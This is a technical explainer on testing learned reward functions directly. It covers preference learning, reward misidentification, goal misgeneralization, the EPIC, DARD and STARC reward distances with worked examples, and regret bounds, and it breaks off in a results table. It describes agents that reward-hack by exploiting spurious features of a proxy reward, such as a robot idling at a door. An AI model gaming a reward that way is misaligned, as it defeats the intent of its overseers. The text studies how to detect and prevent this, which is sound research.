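# Testing learned rewards directly: reward distances, retraining, altered environments and interpretability

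## Why a well-behaved agent does not prove that its reward is right

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. A reward function, or reward, produces the scores, and training adjusts the agent so that it scores as highly as it can. In a board game, a programmer can write the whole reward in one line, such as a point for a win. For most tasks outside games, the reward is harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. People can recognise a properly scrambled egg, but they cannot easily write a formula that identifies one from the robot's sensor readings. For such tasks, engineers infer the reward from human data, such as demonstrations, labels or choices between two pieces of behaviour. The result is called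 a learned reward, or usually a reward model in work on language models.

Researchers mostly look for errors in a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching how the agent behaves. The reason to test the reward itself is that good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, because many different rewards can produce the same behaviour in one setting and very different behaviour in another.

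### States, actions and returns

At each moment the environment is in some state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the joint angles of a robot arm. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The state, action and next state make up a transition, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. A sequence of consecutive transitions is a trajectory.

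A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 at the first step, 9 at the second and 8.1 at the third. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. It depends on the reward, but also on where runs begin and which states the agent's actions can reach.

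### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for getting scores out of pairwise choices. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the learned function gives to the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

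P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

With r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first option is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training adjusts the reward function until these predicted chances fit the choices people made. Elo ratings in chess likewise use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The comparisons therefore do not determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues had to set it by convention.

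An obvious way to check a learned reward is to hold back some comparisons and count how many it ranks correctly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that a reward can pass this check and still produce a policy that usually fails. For three simulated robot tasks, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a reference reward, which they took as correct. In one task, an arm has to move its tip to a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it made the arm fold up and spin, and succeeded in only 10% of runs, against 83% for a policy trained on the reference reward. In a second task, scratching an itch on a person's arm, the learned reward ranked 92.8% of unseen pairs correctly, but its policy succeeded in 1.3% of runs, against 97% with the reference reward.

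Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. The held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, but an agent in training moves away from both towards whatever scores highest, and may reach states that no comparison covered.

### The rollout method and its two errors

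Because accuracy on held-out pairs is such limited evidence, researchers usually judge a learned reward by the behaviour it produces. They train a policy on the reward and examine its runs, or rollouts. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. For a language model, it requires a complete round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model trains on the scores of a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the gold standard but prohibitively expensive.

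Judging a reward by the agent trained on it can also fail a good reward, because training can go wrong even when the reward is right. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) constructed such a case in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They squeezed the scores of a reference reward together while keeping every ranking intact, so the resulting reward model was perfectly accurate. They then trained a small language model on it, and trained further copies on five ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. Over the same amount of training, quality by the reference reward rose markedly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. When all the likely answers get nearly the same score, the gradient that the training algorithm follows is close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given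 improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The disadvantage is in speed, however. In longer runs the inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner, and optimising them can even lower true quality.

The outcome also depends on the model being trained. Razin and colleagues found that different reward models worked best for different language models, and *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, identifies shared lineage between the policy and the reward model as an important factor in RLHF results. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the choice of algorithm, the network architecture and the computing budget may also affect the result. It also points out that human approval is used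 both to train the model and to evaluate it, so a mistake that fools people during training is likely to fool them during evaluation.

Researchers who have an example of good behaviour can tell a bad reward from bad training by scoring both the good and the bad behaviour with the learned reward. Tien and colleagues did this for the robot arm. The learned reward gave the spinning policy 45.0 and the competent policy 3.4, which showed that training had worked and the reward was wrong.

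The opposite error, a bad reward that passes the test, is harder to catch because the agent behaves well. Gleave and colleagues give an example. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and people prefer A to B and B to C. The learned reward instead ranks them A, C, B. The agent will go to A in every test where A is available. But in a new environment where A is out of reach, it will go to C, the state people like least.

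Regret is the return of the best available policy minus the return of the policy trained on the learned reward, with both returns measured by the reference reward. Suppose A is worth 10 to people, B 6 and C nothing. While A is open, the agent goes there and the regret is 10 − 10 = 0. Once A is closed, the agent goes to C and the regret is 6 − 0 = 6, although the learned reward has not changed. Gleave and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Every policy then earns the same return, so the regret is zero for any learned reward.

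Another of their examples involves a subtler change than a closed door. Two rewards on a small grid lead to the same best route as long as every step succeeds, but one of them includes a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. If the floor becomes slippery, the best policy under that reward takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling. Tests on a dry floor would not distinguish the two rewards.

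### Spurious features, and a fault that looks the same

Wrong rankings like A, C, B often come from a spurious feature, which is something the learned reward responds to because it accompanied success in the training data, although people do not want it for its own sake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the standard example, in which a network learns to copy a human driver. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, so it matches the recorded drives closely but drives badly on the road. If the dashboard is masked, the network has to rely on seeing the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

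Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, carried the example over to rewards. In the recorded drives, good braking and a lit brake light always occur together, so the learned reward may give points for braking when the light is on. Such a reward scores the recordings well but does not capture the reason for braking. The same problem can arise with robots that handle objects. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a learned reward that could score a small red box above a large blue one because of its colour, even though the person's preference had been about size.

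An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward function was correct throughout and would have given nothing for reaching the end without the coin, but the policy had generalised wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, which it distinguishes from goal misspecification, where the goal itself is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one.

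A faulty reward and a faulty policy can make an agent act the same way, but they need different repairs. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the policy problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the policy to minimize its worst-case regret across environments. Both remedies rely on a correct reward. If the reward gave points for reaching the right-hand end, more varied levels would only make the agent better at getting there. Scoring the bad run with the learned reward helps to identify the fault, since a high score suggests that the reward is wrong and a low score suggests that the policy is.

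### Why comparing the numbers also misleads

When a reference reward exists, the size of its difference from the learned reward on each transition is a poor guide to whether the learned reward is right, although this comparison doesn't require an agent.

Large differences between two reward functions can be harmless. Multiplying every reward by 1,000, for example, does not change the best policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) analyses a less obvious case, called potential shaping. Each state s is given any number Φ(s), its potential, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose there are two routes from a start to a goal, one through a corridor and one through a garden, with no discounting (γ = 1). The potentials are 1 for the start, 4 for the corridor, −2 for the garden and 3 for the goal.

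| Route | Original rewards | Added terms | New rewards | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, corridor, goal | 0, 10 | +3, −1 | 3, 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Start, garden, goal | −1, 10 | −3, +5 | −4, 15 | 9 | 11 |

The corridor's potential of 4 is added when the agent enters and subtracted when it leaves, and the garden's −2 cancels in the same way. The total added on either route is therefore the goal's potential minus the start's, which is 2, so the corridor stays better by 1. With discounting, the added terms on a path of T steps sum to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). On an endless path the first term shrinks to zero, and the second depends only on where the run began, which the policy cannot influence. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling, any other kind of change to the reward may change which policy is best in some environment.

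Small differences between rewards can be serious. Michaud and colleagues note that swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change the policy substantially. A single swap between nearly equal rewards does little harm, but small errors add up over time. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, after which the run ends. A learned reward is identical except that it also gives 0.01 for each step the robot spends turning on the spot. With γ = 0.9999, turning for ever is worth 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100, so the best policy under the learned reward never delivers the parcel, even though the two rewards differ by at most 0.01 on any single transition.

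A sensible comparison of rewards therefore has to ignore scale and shaping and keep everything else. EPIC, a distance between rewards devised by Gleave and colleagues, aims to do this. But it still requires a reward to compare against, and Michaud and colleagues observe that people learn rewards precisely where nobody can write the correct one down.

### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual edit can test a learned reward without the tester knowing the correct score for any scene. The tester changes one aspect of an environment or text, says beforehand whether the intended reward should change, and compares the scores before and after. De Haan and colleagues used this logic for the driver. Switching the brake light on or off by hand does not change the expert's braking, so the light cannot be its cause. To test a learned reward, the tester would keep the road scene and the braking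 fixed and switch only the light, which should leave the score unchanged. Removing the pedestrian should lower the score for braking. If the score changes with the light but not with the pedestrian, the reward depends on the wrong feature.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues built a testing method for language software on the same two expectations, that some edits should leave the output unchanged and others should move it in a stated direction. One commercial program for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed 20.8% of tests in which only a place name changed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses edits of the second kind to test reward models on mathematics. The reward should fall when a wrong final answer replaces the correct one in a solution that is otherwise unchanged, and rise when the correct answer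 is put into a wrong solution.

The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the edit changes one attribute and leaves everything else the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that this is impossible for text and uses approximate rewrites by a language model instead. *Compared to What?* (2026) warns that models may react to any rewording, so a shift in output means little until the tester has compared it with the shift that harmless edits cause. For agents that act over many steps, a changed score may only reflect harmless reward shaping.

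These ideas lead to six kinds of test, which differ in whether they need a reference reward:

- Reward distances compare two rewards over many transitions without training an agent, and to show that a learned reward is correct they need a reference reward.
- Relearning, which McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied, trains a new, randomly initialised policy on the frozen reward, and can do without a reference reward if people judge the behaviour.
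- Hand-made edits to an environment need only a stated expectation of how the intended reward should respond.
- Automatic searches look for environments in which the learned reward leads an agent astray, and need a reference reward if they measure success by regret.
- Rewritten texts apply counterfactual edits to language reward models, again with a stated expectation in place of a reference reward.
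- Interpretability methods look for the features that a reward model uses, and leave it to a person, without a reference reward, to decide whether those features belong there.

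## What can be proved about the distance between two rewards

A useful distance between two rewards should be zero when they lead to the same choices, and small only when replacing one with the other can do little harm. Two rewards with different numbers may favour the same policies, but an ordinary distance is zero only between identical objects. The theory therefore uses pseudometrics, which satisfy the other rules of distance but may be zero between different objects.

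The main pseudometrics for rewards are EPIC (2020), DARD (2022) and STARC (2023). Each rewrites both rewards in a standard form, a step called canonicalisation, and then compares the results. For EPIC and STARC, a theorem connects the distance to regret.

### EPIC

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Gleave and colleagues designed it to ignore the two harmless differences described earlier, scale and potential shaping. Its standard form of a reward R is

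C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Small letters stand for the transition being scored. Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E for the average over those draws. The formula thus starts with the reward for the transition and adjusts it by three averages:

- The average reward for leaving s′, times γ, is added. Shaping put γΦ(s′) into the original reward, and every reward for leaving s′ contains −Φ(s′), so the two cancel.
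- The average reward for leaving s is subtracted. Shaping put −Φ(s) into the original reward and into every reward for leaving s, so subtracting the average removes it.
- The average reward over all transitions, times γ, is subtracted. This removes any constant added to every reward, along with the average potentials that the other two terms leave behind.

The last cancellation works only if S and S′ come from the same distribution over states.

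The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a coverage distribution, which is a chosen set of transitions with weights. Correlation takes no notice of scale. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

so perfectly correlated rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated rewards at about 0.71, and exact opposites at 1.

### A depot and a door

A world with only two places, a depot and a door, can be worked through by hand. At each step, a robot either stays where it is or moves to the other place. People want it to carry parcels out, so the intended reward is 1 for each move from the depot to the door. The learned reward is 1 for every step that ends at the door, including steps when the robot stays there. The discount factor is 0.5, and canonicalisation weights both places equally.

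| Move | Intended reward | Learned reward | Intended, standard form | Learned, standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| Depot to door | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Door to depot | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Door to door | 0 | 1 | −0.125 | 0.5 |

Under the intended reward, the average is 0.5 for moves that leave the depot, 0 for moves that leave the door, and 0.25 for all four moves. The standard form for the move from depot to door is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. Under the learned reward, all three averages are 0.5, so the standard form for the same move is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5.

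Shaping does not change these values. A potential of 0 at the depot and 2 at the door changes the four intended rewards to 0, 2, −2 and −1, but the formula still gives −0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and −0.125.

Both standard forms average zero over the four moves, so their correlation ρ is the average of their product divided by the square root of the product of their average squares. The average product is 0.0625 and the average squares are 0.078125 and 0.25, so ρ = 0.0625 / √(0.078125 × 0.25) ≈ 0.447. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2) ≈ √(0.553/2) ≈ 0.53.

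The two rewards lead to different behaviour. The best policy for the intended reward shuttles back and forth, and its return from the depot is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.33. The best policy for the learned reward goes to the door and stays there. It collects the intended reward once, for a return of 1, so the regret is 0.33.

Suppose the coverage distribution contains only moves that leave the depot. The standard forms are then −0.375 and 0.375 for one reward and −0.5 and 0.5 for the other. They are perfectly correlated, so the distance is 0. Being at the door is a spurious feature here, because it accompanies success on every trip out of the depot. EPIC detects it only if the comparison includes steps on which the robot is at the door without having just delivered anything.

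### The regret bound and the constant K

Bounds of this kind rest on a short argument. Suppose that for each of two policies, the returns under rewards 1 and 2 differ by at most u, and that the second policy's return under reward 2 is at least as high as the first's. The first policy's return under reward 1 is at most u above its return under reward 2, and the second policy's return under reward 1 is at most u below its return under reward 2. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore lowers the return under reward 1 by at most 2u.

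If two rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, their returns differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), so a policy that is optimal for one has a regret of at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the other. For the parcel robot that earned 0.01 for turning on the spot, with γ = 0.9999, this bound is 200, which is 20 times the reward of 10 for a delivery.

Gleave and colleagues proved a bound in terms of the EPIC distance instead. The regret from following the best policy for reward B, when A is the reward that counts, is at most

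16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ is the size of reward A, measured from the squares of its values. The constant K describes how well the coverage distribution covers what the agents will do. For every transition and every time step, K times the transition's weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either of the two best policies makes that transition at that time.

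In the depot-and-door world, each of the four moves has weight 0.25, and the best policies make their moves with certainty, so K = 4. The intended reward has size 1 if size means the square root of the summed squares. The bound is then 16 × 4 × 1 × 0.526 / 0.5 ≈ 67. No policy can earn more than 1.33, so the bound rules nothing out. It would be informative only at distances below about 0.01. Weighting the squares by coverage would halve the size and double that threshold.

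When coverage includes only moves that leave the depot, no K is large enough. The learned policy stays at the door, a move that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, and no multiple of zero is as large as the policy's probability of making it. The theorem therefore does not apply, so a distance of 0 with a regret of 0.33 does not contradict it. This case also uses different weights for canonicalisation and correlation. Gleave and colleagues allow that, but a later analysis found that it invalidates some of their theoretical results.

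Coverage that weights all transitions equally always gives a finite K, which is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 40,000 for a 10 × 10 grid with four actions. Leaving out transitions that will never occur lowers K and tightens the bound, but the bound no longer holds if an omitted transition does occur. Ideally, coverage would match what the two best policies do, but testers usually cannot know this without training them.

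The distance does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, so by the theorem, one measurement bounds the regret in every environment where the same K holds, including environments nobody has tested. The rollout method cannot give a bound that covers all these environments.

### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC is meant to cover every possible environment, so it has to score transitions that cannot happen in the present one. It averages over randomly paired states, which may include a household robot moving from the kitchen to the bedroom in one step. A hand-written reward gives a definite value for such a jump, but a learned reward was never trained on anything like it, so its value there may be arbitrary.

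A single wrong value does little harm. Under a formula that Gleave and colleagues proved, an error of 1,000 on one transition shifts the standard form of other transitions by at most about 2.5 when there are 100 equally weighted states and four equally weighted actions. But most transitions between pairs of states may be impossible, and EPIC's averages would then consist mainly of rewards for transitions that can't happen. In a 10 × 10 grid, for example, there are 10,000 ways to pair a starting state with a next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of those transitions.

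Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, to avoid most of these evaluations. It uses a model of the environment, which may itself be learned, to draw next states that can really follow. The standard form becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The formula still cancels shaping, and the second step is the same correlation as in EPIC. The distance now assumes that the environment will respond to actions in deployment much as it does during the test.

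The last term does not fully solve the problem, because it scores steps from S′ to S″ even though S″ was drawn as a successor of s′ rather than of S′. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that such steps may fall outside the training data, but these steps are much closer to real ones than EPIC's jumps. DARD also has trouble when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because subtracting the neighbours' rewards leaves little except noise in the learned reward.

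DARD was introduced without a regret bound, so two rewards might be close by its measure and still lead to very different returns.

### STARC

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) defined a family of distances for a given environment, called Standardised Reward Comparison metrics. Once the environment is fixed, two rewards can differ in another harmless way. Suppose pressing a lift's button takes a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. One reward gives 1 on the first floor and 0 on the second, and another gives 0.5 on either. Pressing the button has an expected reward of 0.5 in both cases, so each policy does equally well under either reward. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, a change in how reward is spread over the possible next states that preserves its average. Arbitrary rewards on impossible transitions are an extreme case, since those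 transitions have probability zero.

A STARC distance takes three steps. The first is a linear canonicalisation that removes both shaping and S′-redistribution, and nothing else. The second divides the result by its size, which removes scale. The third measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are. The researchers' main example of the first step, Value-Adjusted Levelling, is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

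where S′ is drawn from the environment's real response to action a, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the two V terms remove the shaping.

In the depot and door example, a policy that chooses at random gives the intended reward V = 0.75 at the depot and 0.25 at the door. The depot-to-door entry therefore becomes 1 − 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.375, the same as in EPIC, and the other entries of the table also agree. If size and distance both use squares, the STARC distance is 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, exactly twice the EPIC distance.

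The standard form shows where the two rewards disagree. A reward in this world can have up to eight values, one for each combination of state, action and next state, but only two numbers matter for choosing a policy. The first is how much better it is to go to the door than to the depot when the robot is at the depot, and the second is the same difference when it is at the door. These numbers are 0.75 and −0.25 for the intended reward, and 1 and 1 for the learned reward. Both rewards favour going to the door from the depot, but once the robot is at the door, the intended reward favours leaving and the learned reward favours staying. Drawn as arrows on a plane, the two pairs of numbers are about 63 degrees apart. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constants, to an angle of this kind.

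### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if a small value guarantees low regret. Formally, there must be a constant U such that, whenever reward 2 rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

Here J₁ is a policy's expected return under reward 1, and max J₁ − min J₁ is the gap in expected return between the best and worst policies. The loss is measured relative to this gap.

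The guarantee covers any pair of policies that reward 2 ranks this way, whereas the original EPIC bound covers only the best policy for each reward. Training often stops short of the best policy, and the difference can be large. Suppose a robot at the depot leaves for the door with probability one half at each step and then stays there for good. This policy scores 1.33 under the learned reward, the same as shuttling, but only 0.67 under the intended reward. Switching from shuttling to this policy loses half of everything at stake, whereas switching to the best policy under the learned reward loses only a quarter.

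A distance is complete if a large value always means that a large loss is possible. Formally, there must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards at distance d, some switch from one policy to another does not lower the return under reward 2 but lowers the return under reward 1 by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

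They also proved that any two sound and complete distances are equivalent up to constants, meaning that each is at most a fixed multiple of the other, so if one approaches zero, the other does too. They therefore describe STARC as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. This claim is narrower in practice than it may sound, because the constants can depend on the environment and may be large. Two STARC distances can still disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the reference, and experiments found that the choice of norm matters.

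### Why EPIC is not sound in this sense

EPIC has a regret bound, which Skalse and colleagues extended to policies that are not optimal. They also proved that EPIC is not sound. Both results hold because EPIC's bound limits regret relative to the size of the reward function, while soundness requires a limit relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. A reward function can be very large even when all policies achieve nearly the same return.

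The proof builds such a case from two rewards that are exact opposites, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. It then adds to both the same large component, which no policy can influence in the given environment, such as a payment that depends on which floor the lift reaches. Suppose that, in EPIC's standard form, this shared component is 100 times the size of the opposed part and uncorrelated with it. The correlation between the two rewards is then 9,999/10,001, and the EPIC distance is 0.01, but optimising one reward still produces the worst possible policy for the other.

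EPIC's bound still holds in this case. Multiplying the distance of 0.01 by a reward size of about 100 gives 1, which is the size of the opposed part. The bound therefore allows the whole loss, though someone who looked only at the distance would wrongly expect a small loss.

Skalse and colleagues argue that loss should be measured against the range of returns, because an absolute loss means little unless we know how much a policy could gain. This is persuasive for a single known environment, but EPIC is meant to cover environments that have not been seen yet. If the robot later gets a lift whose buttons work, a policy can control the large component that the two rewards share.

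EPIC is not complete either. Suppose two rewards are zero except for one action in one state. For that action, the first reward is 1 if the robot stays in place and 0.01 if it moves on, and the second reward has these values swapped. The two rewards rank all policies identically in every environment, since taking that action more often is always better, yet their EPIC distance is above zero. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because in some environments the agent's choices make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by tying the distance to one environment.

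### The same rewards behind a one-way door

That choice has a drawback, which appears if the door locks behind the robot and it has to stay once it arrives. The learned reward then gives 1 on arrival and 1 at every later step, which is exactly twice the intended return for every policy that starts at the depot. Under both rewards, the best policy is to leave at once, so the regret is 0.

| | Door opens both ways | Door locks behind the robot |
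|---|---|---|
| Regret of the learned policy | 0.33 | 0 |
| EPIC distance | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DARD distance | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| STARC distance, halved | 0.53 | 0 |

The EPIC figures weight all four moves equally, and the DARD figures weight the possible moves equally. STARC is exactly right about both worlds. But a tester who measured only with the door locked would get a distance of 0 for a reward that fails as soon as someone repairs the lock. EPIC would have detected the problem in advance, but it would have given a false alarm for as long as the door stayed locked.

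DARD's small remainder of 0.06 comes from its last term. For a robot that waits at the depot, this term includes a step from the door back to the depot, which can no longer happen. If the learned reward gave that step an extreme value, the DARD distance would change without changing any policy. Skalse and colleagues make the same criticism using a three-state cycle in which actions have no effect. They also note that a reward and its DARD form may rank policies differently, because the last term depends on s and s′ jointly, which shaping never does.

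### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results still require a reference reward, but Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. One is to build a stand-in for the reference from a large set of human data. By the triangle inequality, if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. The distance between the stand-in and the true reward still has to be bounded some other way.

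The other remedy is to compare many learned rewards and trust the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at a similar result. This is weak protection against spurious features. If the door and the delivery always appear together in the training data, different methods may all learn to reward the door, and the largest cluster will then consist of rewards with the same fault.

Most of the theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. Gleave and colleagues extend their bound to continuous spaces for rewards that do not change too abruptly, replacing K with a measure of the distance between distributions. The theorems for STARC cover only finite environments, although testers can estimate the STARC distance in continuous ones.

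Computing a STARC distance requires information about how the environment responds, but samples are enough, and a tester who can run the deployment environment can collect them there. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing V is an iterative process that can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues stress that the policy behind V stays fixed and can be any policy, including a random one. Estimating the value of a fixed policy doesn't require searching for a better one, so a failed search can't make a good reward look bad, but the estimation can still be slow in a large environment.

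Testers also rarely have values for every transition the formulas use. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested how this affects EPIC in a world of eight states. They added random shaping to a constant reward of 1 and computed the standard form of one transition's reward 1,000 times, with new shaping each time. With all transitions available, the result was always the same, as the theory requires. With about a third missing, the standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. The estimate still divides by the full number of transitions when some are missing, so the shaping doesn't fully cancel.

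The SRRD distance computes its averages from the sampled transitions and adds four terms to cancel the shaping that remains. With full information, shaping does not affect the distance, but with incomplete samples the cancellation is only approximate. SRRD also has a regret bound, under which the difference in returns vanishes as the distance approaches zero.

### From training error to regret

The depot and door example also shows why a nearly perfect fit to the training data guarantees little. Suppose the training data come from a robot that always leaves the depot for the door. At the door, it returns to the depot 99 times in 100 and otherwise stays for one step. The learned reward is wrong only about staying at the door, which makes up 0.33% of the robot's steps when they are weighted by the discount. On this data, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is 0.992.

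A policy that optimises the learned reward stays at the door for ever, and the intended return falls from 1.33 to 1. If the training robot had stayed even less often, the average error could have been as small as one likes, while the regret would have remained at about a third. EPIC's constant K has the same difficulty with such data: it would have to be 299, because the move that the new policy always makes is so rare in the data.

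*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this pattern to define reward hacking. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the one that produced the training data. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. The robot at the door is a reward hacker by this definition. In one of the paper's examples, a designer scores self-driving cars by average traffic speed, which correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally but stops doing so once the cars optimise speed.

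They argue that stricter definitions don't describe real cases. A limit on the largest difference between the two rewards is unrealistic, because real proxies can be wrong by any amount in situations that rarely arise under the base policy. Under an earlier definition, a proxy turned out to be "unhackable" only if it was a multiple of the true reward.

A correlation can still support a guarantee if the new policy stays close to the old one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a lower bound on the true improvement, building on a similar result by Laidlaw and colleagues. Both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the base policy's behaviour. In a slightly weaker and simpler form, the bound is then

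true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where r is the correlation and χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when a policy spends its time on things the base policy seldom did.

For the robot at the door, √(1 − r²) is only 0.12, but √χ² is 8.6. Converted back into returns, the formula's bound on the loss is 0.334, almost exactly the actual loss of 0.331, whereas EPIC's bound was 67.

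The formula also explains why developers often penalise a language model during training for departing from its initial behaviour. They usually measure that departure by how much the probabilities of individual actions change. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend χ² over visited states and actions instead, because a small change in an agent's actions can lead it to very different states. People can estimate r by judging ordinary behaviour, which is easier than writing a reference reward for every situation. However, the guarantee only covers policies that stay near that behaviour, not an agent that optimises the learned reward without restraint.

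Two rewards at distance zero can still differ in how easily an agent learns from them. EPIC and STARC deliberately ignore scale and shaping, but engineers add shaping to make learning faster. Razin and colleagues observed that learning can be slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and proved in a simplified setting that it can be arbitrarily slower than with a model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. Researchers have to train an agent to find out what it will learn from a reward in practice.

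## How well measured distances predict what an agent will do

The theorems limit how much an agent can lose when the distance is small, but the limits are often too loose to rule anything out. Researchers have therefore tested the distances in simulated tasks with a known reference reward. They measure each reward's distance from the reference, train agents on each reward, and check whether smaller distances produce better agents.

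The studies multiply EPIC and DARD distances by 1,000, so uncorrelated rewards are about 707 apart and exact opposites 1,000.

### EPIC in a maze

Gleave and colleagues ran the main test of EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards:

- One fitted numerical labels for individual steps (regression).
- One learned from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour.
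- Two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from an expert's demonstrations. A reward network learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to score well on that network. One version scored states only, and the other scored states and actions.

The labels, comparisons and demonstrations all came from the reference reward or from a policy trained on it, so human error played no part.

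The researchers measured every distance over three coverage distributions, which came from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that has a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step. They then trained new agents on each reward, with nine runs in the original maze and nine in a maze with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze runs straight into the wall.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
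|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
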